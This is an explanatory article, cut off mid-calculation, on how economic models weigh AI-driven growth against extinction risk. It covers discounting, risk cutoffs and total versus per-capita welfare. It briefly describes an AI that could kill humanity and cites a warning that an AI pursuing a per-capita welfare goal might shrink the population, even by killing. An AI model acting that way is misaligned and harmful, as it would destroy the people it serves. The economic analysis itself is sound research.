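# Total versus per-capita welfare in economic models of AI and human extinction

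## How economists weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction

Economic models of AI and extinction compare two futures. Without advanced AI, consumption per person keeps growing at about 2% a year, as it has in the United States for the past 150 years. With advanced AI, growth jumps to 10% a year, but the AI may kill everyone. Economists use these models to work out how large the chance of extinction can be before the extra growth is no longer worth the risk.

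The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, posed the problem using growth rates of 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. He deliberately chose a generous figure for growth with AI. Consumption doubles in about 35 years at 2% and in about seven at 10%, so someone who starts with $40,000 a year has about $80,000 after 35 years without AI and about $1.3 million with it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, try rates from 5% to 40%, and think 20% to 30% possible if the economy comes to grow as fast as computing power has.

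### The planner and the gamble

The models give the decision to a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who picks the policy with the highest expected social welfare. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the actual decision, and they suspect that such people fear extinction less than most. Competition also distorts the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build AI. Its planner counts the harm of ruin to both developers and has no rival to beat, while the developer that more distrusts the other's safety work has the stronger reason to hurry. The planner's answer is therefore a standard for judging what people do rather than a good prediction of it.

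Expected welfare means the welfare of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose the planner scores the future without AI at 100, the future with a successful AI at 120, and extinction at 0. If the AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, building it has an expected score of 0.9 × 120 = 108, and the planner goes ahead. At a 20% risk the expected score is 96, and the planner refuses. The planner is indifferent at a risk of 1 − 100/120, or about 17%. This is the risk cutoff, and in general

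risk cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with successful AI).

The planner calculates the two scores by adding up utility, a measure of how well life goes for people, over all future years. Time preference (ρ) is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts utility merely because it comes later. At 2%, utility 35 years from now counts for half as much as utility today, and one unit a year forever adds up to 1/0.02 = 50 units.

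Discounting future welfare keeps the sum finite. Growiec and Prettner point out that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, and any future that ends is worse. But discounting has awkward results over long periods. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, gives the example of a 5% rate, at which one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now. At 2%, one life today still outweighs about 22,000 future lives over the same period.

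### One-off risk and continuing hazard

The danger from AI can come all at once or year after year, and the models differ on which they assume.

A one-off risk (δ) is a probability of extinction that applies once, when the AI is deployed. If δ is 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving deployment, and if it survives, it is safe from then on. A continuing hazard (h) is a yearly probability of extinction that lasts as long as the AI is in use, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). If h is 1%, that chance is 90% after ten years, 67% after forty and 37% after a hundred.

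A constant hazard, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. Humanity can last indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough that its sum over all years is finite. For example, a hazard that starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 2% a year adds up to 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, which leaves a long-run survival chance of e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

Jones uses a one-off risk when he calculates cutoffs for growth that unfolds over time. Growiec and Prettner think this leaves out too much. They let the hazard vary from year to year because an AI's goals might suit humans at first and drift later, or the side effects of very fast growth might build up unnoticed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a related distinction between "transition risk", which comes from introducing a new technology, and "state risk", which comes from living with existing technology.

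The timing of the risk matters because the planner discounts later years. A one-off catastrophe takes away the whole future at the start, while a continuing hazard mostly threatens those later years. A constant hazard h has the same effect as adding h to the rate of time preference ρ, since e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ+h)t). A planner with 2% time preference who faces a 1% hazard values the steady stream above at 1/0.03, or about 33 units, instead of the 50 it would be worth without the hazard. The same form appears in older models of individual mortality, and *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) combines the two, with both personal death and extinction as reasons to discount.

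The simplest models also assume that a future without AI would be perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize this assumption in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. Dangerous technologies already exist, and further progress may bring protection against them or make people rich enough to pay for it. If AI would remove dangers that would otherwise remain, the models should give the future without AI a lower score, which raises the risk cutoff.

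### From consumption to utility

An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the planner cannot simply add up consumption. The usual formula for one person's utility in one year, with consumption c, is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature of utility (γ) sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of the next dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three quarters if γ is 2.

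These models set the utility of death to zero. For a fixed set of people this is only a choice of scale, because adding the same number to the utility of every outcome, including death, doesn't change how gambles compare. But once death is set at zero, the level of utility while alive matters a great deal. With γ = 2 and no constant ū, utility is −1/c, which is negative however rich people become, so the planner would prefer extinction. The constant fixes this by setting how much better it is to be alive than dead. Growiec and Prettner, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner, achieve the same thing by choosing the units of consumption so that utility is zero at c = 1, and people who consume more than that have lives better than death.

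When γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows, so utility rises toward ū but never reaches it. The table sets today's consumption at 1 and chooses ū so that today's utility is 6, a figure explained below. This requires ū to be 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
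|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.495 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 7.00 | 6.50 |

At γ = 2, even unlimited consumption raises a year's utility by only a sixth, and the first tenfold increase provides most of that gain. This is why the planner in Jones's model accepts large risks at γ = 1 but only small ones at γ = 2.

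Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1, in line with most estimates of how individuals treat risk. They warn that those estimates concern ordinary choices about consumption, and that nobody knows how well they apply to gambles with human survival.

### The value of a year of life

The constant ū has to come from somewhere, and economists infer it from what people give up to avoid dying. Suppose a person faces a small probability p of losing a year of life. The expected loss is p × u(c). To remove the danger she would pay some amount x, which costs her about u′(c) × x in utility, where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. She is indifferent when the two are equal, at x = p × u(c)/u′(c). A whole year of life is therefore worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. Dividing by her consumption gives the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

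v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

If utility were proportional to consumption, v would equal 1, and a year of life would be worth a year's spending. Diminishing marginal utility makes v larger. The dollars that buy food and shelter are worth far more to a person than the last dollar she spends, but multiplying her spending by u′(c) values every dollar as if it were the last.

The evidence for v comes from the value of a statistical life. If 1,000 people each pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, they spend $10 million and prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Jones applies this figure to a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which gives $250,000 per year of life. He divides this by annual consumption of about $40,000 per person and gets roughly 6, so a 1% chance of losing a year of life is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption.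 Because u′(c) equals 1 when today's consumption is 1, v and u are equal today, which gives the 6 in the table.

A v of six is on the high side. Adhami, Bils and colleagues, including Jones, get 4.87 for the United States in 2006 in *Population and Welfare* (2025), using a value of a statistical life of $7.4 million and consumption of $38,000. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones keeps the $10 million value but puts consumption in 2023 at $56,000, which gives about 4.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 4, partly because their planner is responsible for other countries as well as the United States. A lower v makes the planner more willing to risk extinction for faster growth.

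These figures all describe rich countries, but extinction would kill everyone. Using logarithmic utility, Adhami and colleagues estimate that v averaged 2.7 across 101 countries in 2019 and was just under 2 in Ethiopia. Higher curvature fits poor countries badly. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility falls to zero at a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and with γ = 3 it does so at about $11,100. Many people live on less than these amounts and plainly value their lives. The versions with higher curvature may describe how Americans would feel about getting richer, but they are an unreliable guide to what the world's poor would lose.

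The value of a year of life also rises with income. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, so doubling consumption from c = 1 to c = 2 raises v from 6 to 13. Richer people lose more if they die and benefit less from an extra dollar. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on this when they argue that growth eventually leads a society to spend more on safety.

A harder problem is that people reveal these values when they face risks to themselves. Jones acknowledges that his planner considers a 10% chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He also acknowledges that many people would find the risk of extinction worse. One reason, according to Growiec and Prettner, is that someone who risks only her own life may leave children behind, while extinction leaves no one.

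### Where the models came from

The method comes from health economics. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) valued longer lives by what people would pay for them, and put the gains in American life expectancy over the twentieth century at more than $1.2 million per person. Jones brought the idea into growth theory in 2016, arguing that a society might do better, as it gets richer, to slow its growth or shift its research toward saving lives. Aschenbrenner extended that framework to extinction in a 2020 draft, which he later reworked with Trammell. The draft suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Jones turned to AI in 2023 in work published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), and then studied how much people should spend on reducing the risk. Growiec and Prettner have since added delayed and growing dangers,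 while Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have studied when a society should adopt a risky technology slowly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats the work of Jones and of Acemoglu and Lensman as indispensable, but argues that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what would make life after advanced AI good.

### Whose utility?

So far, u(c) has been one person's utility. If the population stays fixed at N people with constant consumption c, the planner's score for each future is N × u(c)/ρ. N multiplies both scores, so it cancels out of the risk cutoff.

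The choice between total and per-capita welfare matters when the population changes. Suppose 8 billion people are alive today and 10 billion will be alive later, each with a utility of 6. Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive, so before discounting, the later year counts for a quarter more than this one. A planner who uses utility per person values the two years equally. Economists using different measures can agree on the growth rates, the risk and the value of a year of life, and still disagree about how much would be lost in an extinction. The choice of measure depends on whose utility should count and whether the total should grow with the population.

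## Total, per-capita and intermediate welfare

Let N(t) be the number of people alive at time t, and c(t) the consumption of each of them. Total welfare, which economists also call Benthamite welfare, multiplies one person's utility by the number of people alive and adds up the results over all future years, with discounting:

total welfare = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt.

Per-capita welfare, or Millian welfare, leaves out the number of people:

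per-capita welfare = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) dt.

If people alive at the same time have different utilities, u(c) stands for their average.

Growiec and Prettner treat these two measures as the ends of a range:

welfare = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t)^ν × u(c(t)) dt.

The exponent ν (nu) is the population weight. Setting it to 1 gives total welfare, and 0 gives per-capita welfare, since any positive number to the power of zero is 1. Between 0 and 1, extra people count, but less than in proportion to their number. At ν = 0.5, doubling the population multiplies a year's score by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. If the population grows steadily, a positive ν has the same effect as a lower discount rate.

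The planner values having 1% more people, at the same living standard, as much as a ν% rise in everyone's utility. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a planner who uses total welfare (ν = 1) would give up almost 6% of everyone's consumption to have 1% more people. The planner would give up about 3% at ν = 0.5 and nothing at ν = 0.

Growiec and Prettner present these measures as goals that an AI might pursue on humanity's behalf, alongside a Rawlsian measure based only on the worst-off person. They write utility as a function of humanity's total consumption rather than consumption per person. Taken literally, this makes even per-capita welfare depend on population size. With logarithmic utility, doubling the population at the same living standard doubles total consumption, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to that year's welfare even when ν is zero. The formulas above use consumption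 per person, as Jones does, so that ν alone determines how much population size matters.

### More people, and more people who are poorer

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive in some year, each with today's consumption and a utility of 6. In a second version of that year, 16 billion people each consume the same amount. In a third, 10 billion people each consume 10% less, which lowers each person's utility from 6 to 5.89 if utility is logarithmic. The table sets the first version at 100 under every measure.

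| People alive | Consumption per person | Total (ν = 1) | ν = 0.5 | Per-capita (ν = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 billion | 1 | 200 | 141 | 100 |
| 10 billion | 0.9 | 123 | 110 | 98 |

Doubling the population doubles total welfare and leaves per-capita welfare unchanged. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) describe the same case, in which each actual life is replaced by two identical lives lived at the same time. A planner who adds up averages would see no improvement.

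The larger, poorer population is better by total welfare and worse by per-capita welfare. A population weight just above 0.08 is enough to make a planner prefer the 10 billion, because losing 10% of consumption lowers utility by less than 2%, while the population is 25% larger. A planner who uses total welfare would accept a cut of up to 70% in everyone's consumption for the larger population. That cut lowers utility to 4.8, and 10 billion people at 4.8 have the same total welfare as 8 billion at 6. With a curvature of 2 instead of 1, the largest acceptable cut is 55%. Repeating the trade leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, in which an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

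These examples take the size of the population as given. Nerlove, Razin and Sadka (1986), in *Population Policy and Individual Choice*, let the planner choose it. In their model, a single parent has a fixed stock of goods. She consumes some of it and divides the rest equally among n children. Total welfare, B, is the parent's utility plus the children's utilities, and Millian welfare is B/(1 + n). They prove that maximizing total welfare leads to more children than maximizing Millian welfare.

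To prove this, let n_T and B_T be the number of children and the sum of utility chosen under the total measure, and let n_M and B_M be those chosen under the Millian measure. The total choice has the highest possible sum, so B_T ≥ B_M. The Millian choice has the highest possible average, so B_M/(1 + n_M) ≥ B_T/(1 + n_T). If utility is positive, both inequalities can hold only if n_T ≥ n_M.

If utility is negative, the same two inequalities imply that n_T is the smaller number, because every extra person subtracts from the total. A growth model with γ above 1 and no constant ū can therefore make a total planner want fewer people, for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are.

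The result also depends on the economy being modelled. Palivos and Yip (1993), in *Optimal-Population Size and Endogenous Growth*, found that the Benthamite measure led to a smaller population and faster economic growth, the reverse of what earlier work had suggested. Nerlove and colleagues show that parents left to decide for themselves may choose more children than the total planner would want, or fewer than the Millian planner would.

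### Bentham, Mill and the labels

The names come from the utilitarian philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Population economists were using them by 1982, when Nerlove, Razin and Sadka wrote *Population size and the social welfare functions of Bentham and Mill*. A note to that paper traces the attribution to Mill back to the economist Francis Edgeworth's review of Henry Sidgwick's *The Elements of Politics*. Edgeworth first published the review in 1891, 18 years after Mill's death, and reprinted it in *Papers Relating to Political Economy* (1925).

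It is doubtful that Mill held the view now named after him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, his principle was that actions are right to the extent that they promote overall human happiness, which sounds more like a total than an average. But he may not have had the distinction in mind. Kalle Grill's *The Sum of Averages* (2023) recounts Sidgwick's complaint that other utilitarians had overlooked how our actions affect the number of people who will live. A writer who ignores changes in population size doesn't need to choose between the total and the average. Sidgwick himself chose the total.

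Economists now use the labels "Benthamite" and "Millian" without implying much about either philosopher. Renstrom and Spataro call the sum of utilities Benthamite and the welfare of a representative individual Millian. Intermediate versions are also common. *Optimal Population Growth as an Endogenous Discounting Problem* covers measures from the Millian to the Benthamite, and *The Paradox of Doom* does the same in a model of extinction by raising the population's growth factor to a power between 0 and 1.

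Economists do not agree on whether to use total or per-capita welfare by default. Growiec and Prettner associate the Benthamite (total) measure with the standard growth theory of Frank Ramsey, David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans, but Tarsney and colleagues find that macroeconomists and climate economists often use average utility or average consumption in each period. They attribute this partly to convenience and tradition, so an economist's use of a per-capita formula is only weak evidence that they think the number of people is morally irrelevant.

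### Averages over a moment, a generation and all of history

Per-capita welfare, as defined above, takes the average utility of the people alive at each moment and then adds up those averages over time. Readers can easily confuse this with the average utility of everyone who ever lives.

Two different measures of welfare are called Millian, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether there should be a next generation. Nerlove and colleagues average utility over the parent and all her children, while Growiec and Prettner add the second generation's average utility to the first's. Suppose the parent has a utility of 6 whether or not she has children, and that she could have two children with a utility of 5 each. On Nerlove and colleagues' measure, welfare is 16/3, or about 5.3, with children and 6 without, so it would be better for her to have none. On Growiec and Prettner's measure,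 ignoring discounting, welfare is 6 + 5 = 11 with children and 6 without, so it would be better to have them.

Growiec and Prettner call their version "time-indexed average utilitarianism" and cite Grill for it. Grill's proposal, which he calls the Sum of Averages View, is slightly different. He averages the lifetime welfare of everyone born in a given year, then adds up the averages for all years. The economist J. D. Pitchford had already considered averages by generation in 1974, and Partha Dasgupta later rejected them as ad hoc.

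Grill averages the well-being of whole lives, grouped by year of birth, because an average of momentary well-being can rise when someone dies. If two people have utilities of 8 and 4 this year, their average is 6, and the death of the second person raises it to 8. An early death usually makes a life worse as a whole, so it lowers the average for that person's year of birth. Grill also considers counting each whole life in every year that it lasts, but an early death can then still count as an improvement. In his example, one person lives for 80 years with a lifetime well-being of 90. A second lives either for 80 years with a lifetime well-being of 50, or for 70 years with 48. The shorter life is worse for the second person, yet it raises the sum of yearly averages by 130, because a below-average life is no longer counted in the last ten years.

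The economic models use momentary utility, so Grill's protection doesn't apply to them. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI with a Millian goal would aim to keep the population small, possibly by anything from birth control to killing. This problem doesn't arise in their calculations of acceptable risk because population size doesn't enter directly and there is no below-average group whose deaths could raise the average.

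Adding up each generation's average welfare has its own odd results, because the sum depends on when people live. Tarsney and colleagues give an example with three people. Two are born in the first period, with lifetime well-being of 21 and 31, and one is born in the second, with 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. Suppose instead that the person with 21 is born in the second period and all three people are worse off by 1. The averages are then 30 and 15, which add up to 45. The sum of averages has risen even though everyone is worse off, total well-being has fallen from 63 to 60, and the average over all three lives has fallen from 21 to 20.

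Tarsney and colleagues point out that total welfare and the average over all lives are both extreme cases of this method. Putting all of history into one group gives the average over all lives, while putting each person into a separate group gives the total. Growiec and Prettner's ν covers a different range. Lowering ν to zero removes the weight on population size within each year, but welfare is still added up across years, so the result is never the average over all lives.

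Per-capita welfare also differs from concern for people alive now. *The Paradox of Doom* includes a selfish person who cares only about her own consumption, so it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else. With a 2% yearly risk of personal death and no extinction risk, she has a 36% chance of being alive in 50 years, so apart from time preference, she gives that year 36% of the weight she gives this one. A planner who uses per-capita welfare gives it full weight, again apart from time preference, even though most of the people alive then have not been born yet. As long as births replace deaths, only extinction ends the planner's sum of welfare over time.

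### A world with no people

If nobody is alive, utility per person is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Total welfare avoids this problem because multiplying by a population of zero gives zero. The same is true for any ν above zero. At ν = 0 the formula is undefined, so economists have to assign a value to extinction.

Both papers assign zero welfare to the years after extinction. Growiec and Prettner multiply each year's utility by the probability that humanity is still alive, while *The Paradox of Doom* stops adding up utility when humanity dies out. A year without people therefore counts the same as a year in which people are alive but their lives are no better or worse than death.

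The risk cutoff depends heavily on the value assumed for a world without people, and that value cannot be inferred from what people spend to avoid their own deaths. In the earlier example, with scores of 100 without AI and 120 with successful AI, raising the score for extinction from 0 to 50 would raise the cutoff from 17% to 20/70, or 29%. If extinction scored 100, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Under total welfare, extinction must score zero because a sum over no people is zero. A planner who uses per-capita welfare needs a separate reason for choosing zero.

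Grill finds it natural to treat long stretches without conscious life as neutral, but he sees a problem with short gaps. Suppose 100 people are born in year 1, none in year 2 and 100 in year 3. Delaying one birth from year 1 to year 2 gives year 2 an average, and that one person counts for as much as the 100 born the year after. To smooth this out, Grill suggests averaging over 31 years, the year in question and 15 on either side. A year then counts as empty only if nobody is born in that whole period. After extinction, the average would continue for 15 years and then fall to zero.

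Setting per-capita welfare to zero in an empty world also creates a sharp break between extinction and everything short of it. If a disaster kills 99% of people and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged, then in each later year before the population recovers, total welfare is 99% lower than it would have been, and welfare at ν = 0.5 is 90% lower. Per-capita welfare doesn't change. It would stay the same even if only one person survived, and it would fall to zero when that person died. Grill discusses a similar case, in which only one person is alive at any time and she clones herself on her deathbed. He is partly willing to accept that such a world could be as good as a crowded one with equally good lives. For readers who are not, he suggests adding a separate value for having enough births each year.

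The average over all lives ever lived needs no rule for empty years, because people who have died remain in the average. This makes it a poor guide for anyone who thinks extinction is obviously bad. If P people have lived so far with an average well-being of A, and F more would live with an average of B, the survival of humanity changes the overall average by

F × (B − A)/(P + F).

Extinction prevents this change. Apart from the harm to people whose lives it cuts short, it is therefore a loss only if future lives would be better than the average so far. Suppose 100 people have lived, with an average welfare of 40, and 50 more could follow. If those 50 would have 70 each, the average would rise to 50, and extinction would prevent the gain. If they would have 40 each, extinction would make no difference. If they would have 25 each, the average would fall to 35, so extinction would count as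 an improvement even though their lives might be well worth living.

The past therefore affects how bad extinction is. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats the question as a comparison between worlds that share a past but differ in whether humans die out by a certain date. With total or per-capita welfare, the shared past adds the same amount to both worlds and cancels out, but with the average over all lives it does not. Evidence that the ancient Egyptians were happier than historians thought would raise A and make extinction less bad. Philosophers call this the "Egyptology" objection, and Grill adds up yearly averages mainly to avoid it.

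In economic models of AI, growth makes future people richer than past ones, so B will usually be higher than A and extinction will still be a loss. But the loss cannot exceed B − A, however many people would have lived. If the average utility in a year of life so far were 6, and utility could not rise above 7, humanity's entire future could add at most 1 to the average. Under per-capita welfare, extinction would instead reduce welfare by at least 6, before discounting, for every year in which people would have lived as well as they do today.

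## How population growth changes the discount rate and the cost of extinction

Time preference reduces the weight of later years, but population growth increases it when a model counts total welfare. If both rates are constant, they combine into a single discount rate.

### Combining the two rates

Suppose N₀ people are alive today and the population grows at a constant rate n, so that N(t) = N₀ × e^(nt). With a population weight of ν, the number of people enters the welfare formula as

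N(t)^ν = N₀^ν × e^(νnt).

Multiplying this by the time preference factor e^(−ρt) gives N₀^ν × e^(−(ρ−νn)t), so

welfare = N₀^ν × ∫ e^(−rt) × u(c(t)) dt, where r = ρ − νn.

The effective discount rate r equals ρ under per-capita welfare and ρ − n under total welfare. If time preference ρ is 2% and population growth n is 1%, r is 2% under per-capita welfare, 1.5% at ν = 0.5, and 1% under total welfare.

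In 70 years, for example, time preference will have cut the weight on each person's utility to about a quarter, but the population will have doubled. A planner who uses total welfare therefore gives that year about half as much weight as this year, while one who uses per-capita welfare gives it about a quarter as much.

The lower rate also affects how much people save. Groth (2016), in *The basic representative agent model*, studies a family that cares about all its descendants and weights each year's utility by the number of family members. With logarithmic utility, the family spends a share ρ − n of its wealth each year, where wealth includes future wages. At the rates above, it spends 1% a year, while a family of constant size would spend 2%.

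Growth theorists have used both ρ and ρ − n as the discount rate. According to HET Website's *Population Growth*, a page on the history of economic thought, David Cass discounted by ρ alone in 1965, although the population in his model was growing, and Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz defended ρ − n in 1970. The page favors ρ − n, on the grounds that Cass's formula penalizes a future person twice, once for living later and again for belonging to a larger generation. In the example above, each person alive in 70 years would count for about an eighth as much as a person today under Cass's formula, and a quarter as much under ρ − n. Cass's formula is fairer between generations, though, according to the page, since ρ − n gives larger generations more weight.

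### What extinction costs under each measure

If everyone's utility stays at u forever, the integral of e^(−rt) × u is u/r. Dividing by one year's utility gives 1/r, the number of years of present welfare that the planner would lose if everyone died today. With ρ at 2% and n at 1%, the loss is 1/0.02 = 50 years under per-capita welfare, where r = ρ, and 1/0.01 = 100 years under total welfare, where r = ρ − n.

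In general, the total measure multiplies the cost by ρ/(ρ − n):

| Population growth | Cost under per-capita welfare | Cost under total welfare | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 years | 50 years | 1 |
| 0.5% | 50 years | 67 years | 1.33 |
| 1% | 50 years | 100 years | 2 |
| 1.5% | 50 years | 200 years | 4 |

The cost under total welfare grows without limit as n approaches ρ, and it is infinite once n reaches ρ.

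The multiplier is smaller for an impatient planner because the extra value comes mostly from distant years. With population growth of 1%, the multiplier is 3 if time preference is 1.5%, but only 1.25 if time preference is 5%. At a time preference of 2%, the next 50 years make up 63% of the future's value under per-capita welfare and 39% under total welfare.

Rising living standards widen the gap between the value of the future under total welfare and its value under per-capita welfare. Suppose utility is logarithmic, starts at 6, and rises by 0.02 a year because consumption grows at 2%. The future is then worth 6/r + 0.02/r², which is 350 under per-capita welfare and 800 under total welfare, a ratio of 2.3. With a curvature of 2, utility soon levels off, and the ratio is only 2.05.

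A 1% yearly chance of extinction from causes unrelated to AI raises the two discount rates to 3% and 2%, which lowers the multiplier from 2 to 1.5.

A planner who uses total welfare loses more if humanity dies out but also gains more if AI succeeds. The risk cutoff depends on both, so this planner would not necessarily accept only half as much risk from AI.

### Why births make up for deaths but not for extinction

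In Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom*, the only reasons to discount the future are personal death and extinction. Each year humanity dies out with probability h. If it survives, each person dies with probability m, whatever their age, and births then multiply the surviving population by 1 + b. The population therefore grows by a factor of (1 − m)(1 + b) = 1 + n.

A selfish person gives next year's utility a weight of (1 − h)(1 − m), the chance that she will be alive. A dynasty that adds up the utility of all its members uses a weight of (1 − h)(1 + n), or (1 − h)(1 + n)^ν with a population weight of ν.

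Growiec and Prettner also consider the perspective of a "selfish gene", in which a birth counts for less than a death because a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. The weight is then (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. The table converts these weights into yearly discount rates, assuming a 2% risk of extinction, a 1% risk of individual death and α = 0.5. The figures are illustrative.

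| Whose utility counts | Discount rate, population growing 1% | Discount rate, constant population |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Selfish gene | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Dynasty, per-capita welfare | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Dynasty, ν = 0.5 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Dynasty, total welfare | 1.0% | 2.0% |

With a constant population, every dynasty discounts at 2%, which is just the risk of extinction. The population weight makes no difference because (1 + n)^ν equals 1 when n is zero. Births replace the people who die, so individual deaths don't reduce the number of people who will enjoy next year's consumption.

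Births cannot make up for extinction. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a separate 1% chance of dying each year. If about ten die each year and the survivors have ten children, there are still about 1,000 people a century later. Now suppose there is instead a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 die together. The expected number of deaths in the first year is still ten, but if the extinction happens, nobody is left to have children. The chance that anyone is alive after a century is about 37%.

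The model assumes that the dynasty is too large to die out by chance. That is reasonable for a nation but less so for a single family, which a few early deaths could end.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, society's long-run discount factor is the same as the dynasty's under total welfare. The two differ in the early years because society's formula adds up whole lifetimes by date of birth and uses the size of the population as the number of people born each year. Adding up the utility of everyone alive in each year instead removes the difference.

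### Does a greater danger weaken the case for preventing it?

The paradox in the paper's title is that people who come to think extinction is more likely become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

People become more impatient when they perceive a higher risk of extinction. If time preference is 2% a year and the perceived hazard rises from zero to 1% a year, the weight they give to a year 50 years away falls from 37% to 22%. Investments with distant returns, such as a new railway, become less attractive. The effect depends on what people believe, so those who ignore a real danger remain as patient as before.

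The effect on prevention is less clear, because spending on safety lowers the hazard itself. Growiec and Prettner allow for one exception, which is that people who believe a measure will reduce the risk can support it and become more patient at the same time. The exception is large because reducing the risk is the whole purpose of safety spending.

How much the spending reduces the extinction hazard also matters. If utility is constant, welfare is measured per capita and time preference is 2% a year, a continuing annual hazard h makes the future worth 1/(0.02 + h) years of present utility. The next table shows the gain, in years of present utility, from three permanent reductions in h.

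| Hazard at the start | Cut by 0.1 percentage points | Cut by half | Remove entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1% a year | 1.1 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 2% a year | 0.6 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| 10% a year | 0.07 | 6.0 | 41.7 |

The paradox holds for a small cut of fixed size. Cutting a 10% annual hazard by 0.1 percentage points is worth very little, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway. Removing the hazard is worth more when the hazard is larger. The gain from halving it rises with the hazard up to about 2.8% a year, then falls.

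A one-off risk produces no paradox. Removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction saves five years of present utility on average, and removing a 20% chance saves ten. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves half a year of present utility whether the risk starts at 2% or at 50%.

The calculations in Growiec and Prettner's later paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, also go against the paradox. The paper calculates the share of consumption a planner would give up every year to make AI completely safe, assuming logarithmic utility, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. The share is about 25% if there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, should humanity survive that, a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. If both chances are 10%, it is about 94%.

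Even people who don't care about future generations have a strong reason to pay to reduce the risk of extinction, since it would kill them too. At the $10 million value of a statistical life that Jones uses, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

Interest rates offer a rough check on whether fear of extinction is making people less patient, because impatient people save less, which pushes rates up. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that the prospect of rapid growth should also raise rates, so a rise would not show whether investors expected growth or extinction. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quotes a study which found that long-term US bond yields fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for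 weeks. In a simple model, that means investors expected slower growth, less danger, or both. The fall is not evidence of growing impatience, but it is also a weak test of the paradox, because investors may never have thought that the danger had increased.

### When the choice of measure makes no difference

The doubling in the cost of extinction assumes that both planners have the same ρ. But economists often infer ρ from the return on saving, which gives the two planners different values.

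Let R be the yearly return on investment, after inflation and depreciation. The planner can take a dollar from this year's consumption, invest it, and share out 1 + R dollars next year. If the economy is already saving the right amount, this does not change welfare.

Under total welfare, a dollar shared among N people gives each of them 1/N dollars. Each gains u′(c)/N in utility, and together they gain u′(c), so the number of people cancels out. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today for two reasons. Time preference reduces its value by ρ, and because consumption per person grows at a rate g, the utility of an extra dollar falls by γg. The return has to make up for both:

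R = ρ + γg.

Groth reaches the same condition from the family's perspective. A growing family shares its savings among more people, which lowers the return per person by n. But it also discounts the future at ρ − n instead of ρ, so the two effects cancel.

Under per-capita welfare, the planner counts only the rise in average utility, u′(c)/N. Next year's dollar has to be shared among more people, so it raises the average by less. The return has to make up for this too:

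R = ρ + n + γg.

*The Ramsey/Cass-Koopmans (RCK) Model*, a set of lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, derives this condition for a planner who maximizes utility per person. For any population weight ν, the condition is R = ρ + (1 − ν)n + γg. *Asset Returns and Economic Growth* (Baker, DeLong and Krugman, 2005) gives the version for logarithmic utility.

Solving for time preference gives ρ = R − γg − (1 − ν)n. The effective discount rate is then

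r = ρ − νn = R − γg − n.

The population weight has dropped out. Suppose the return is 5%, consumption per person grows at 2%, utility is logarithmic and the population grows at 1%:

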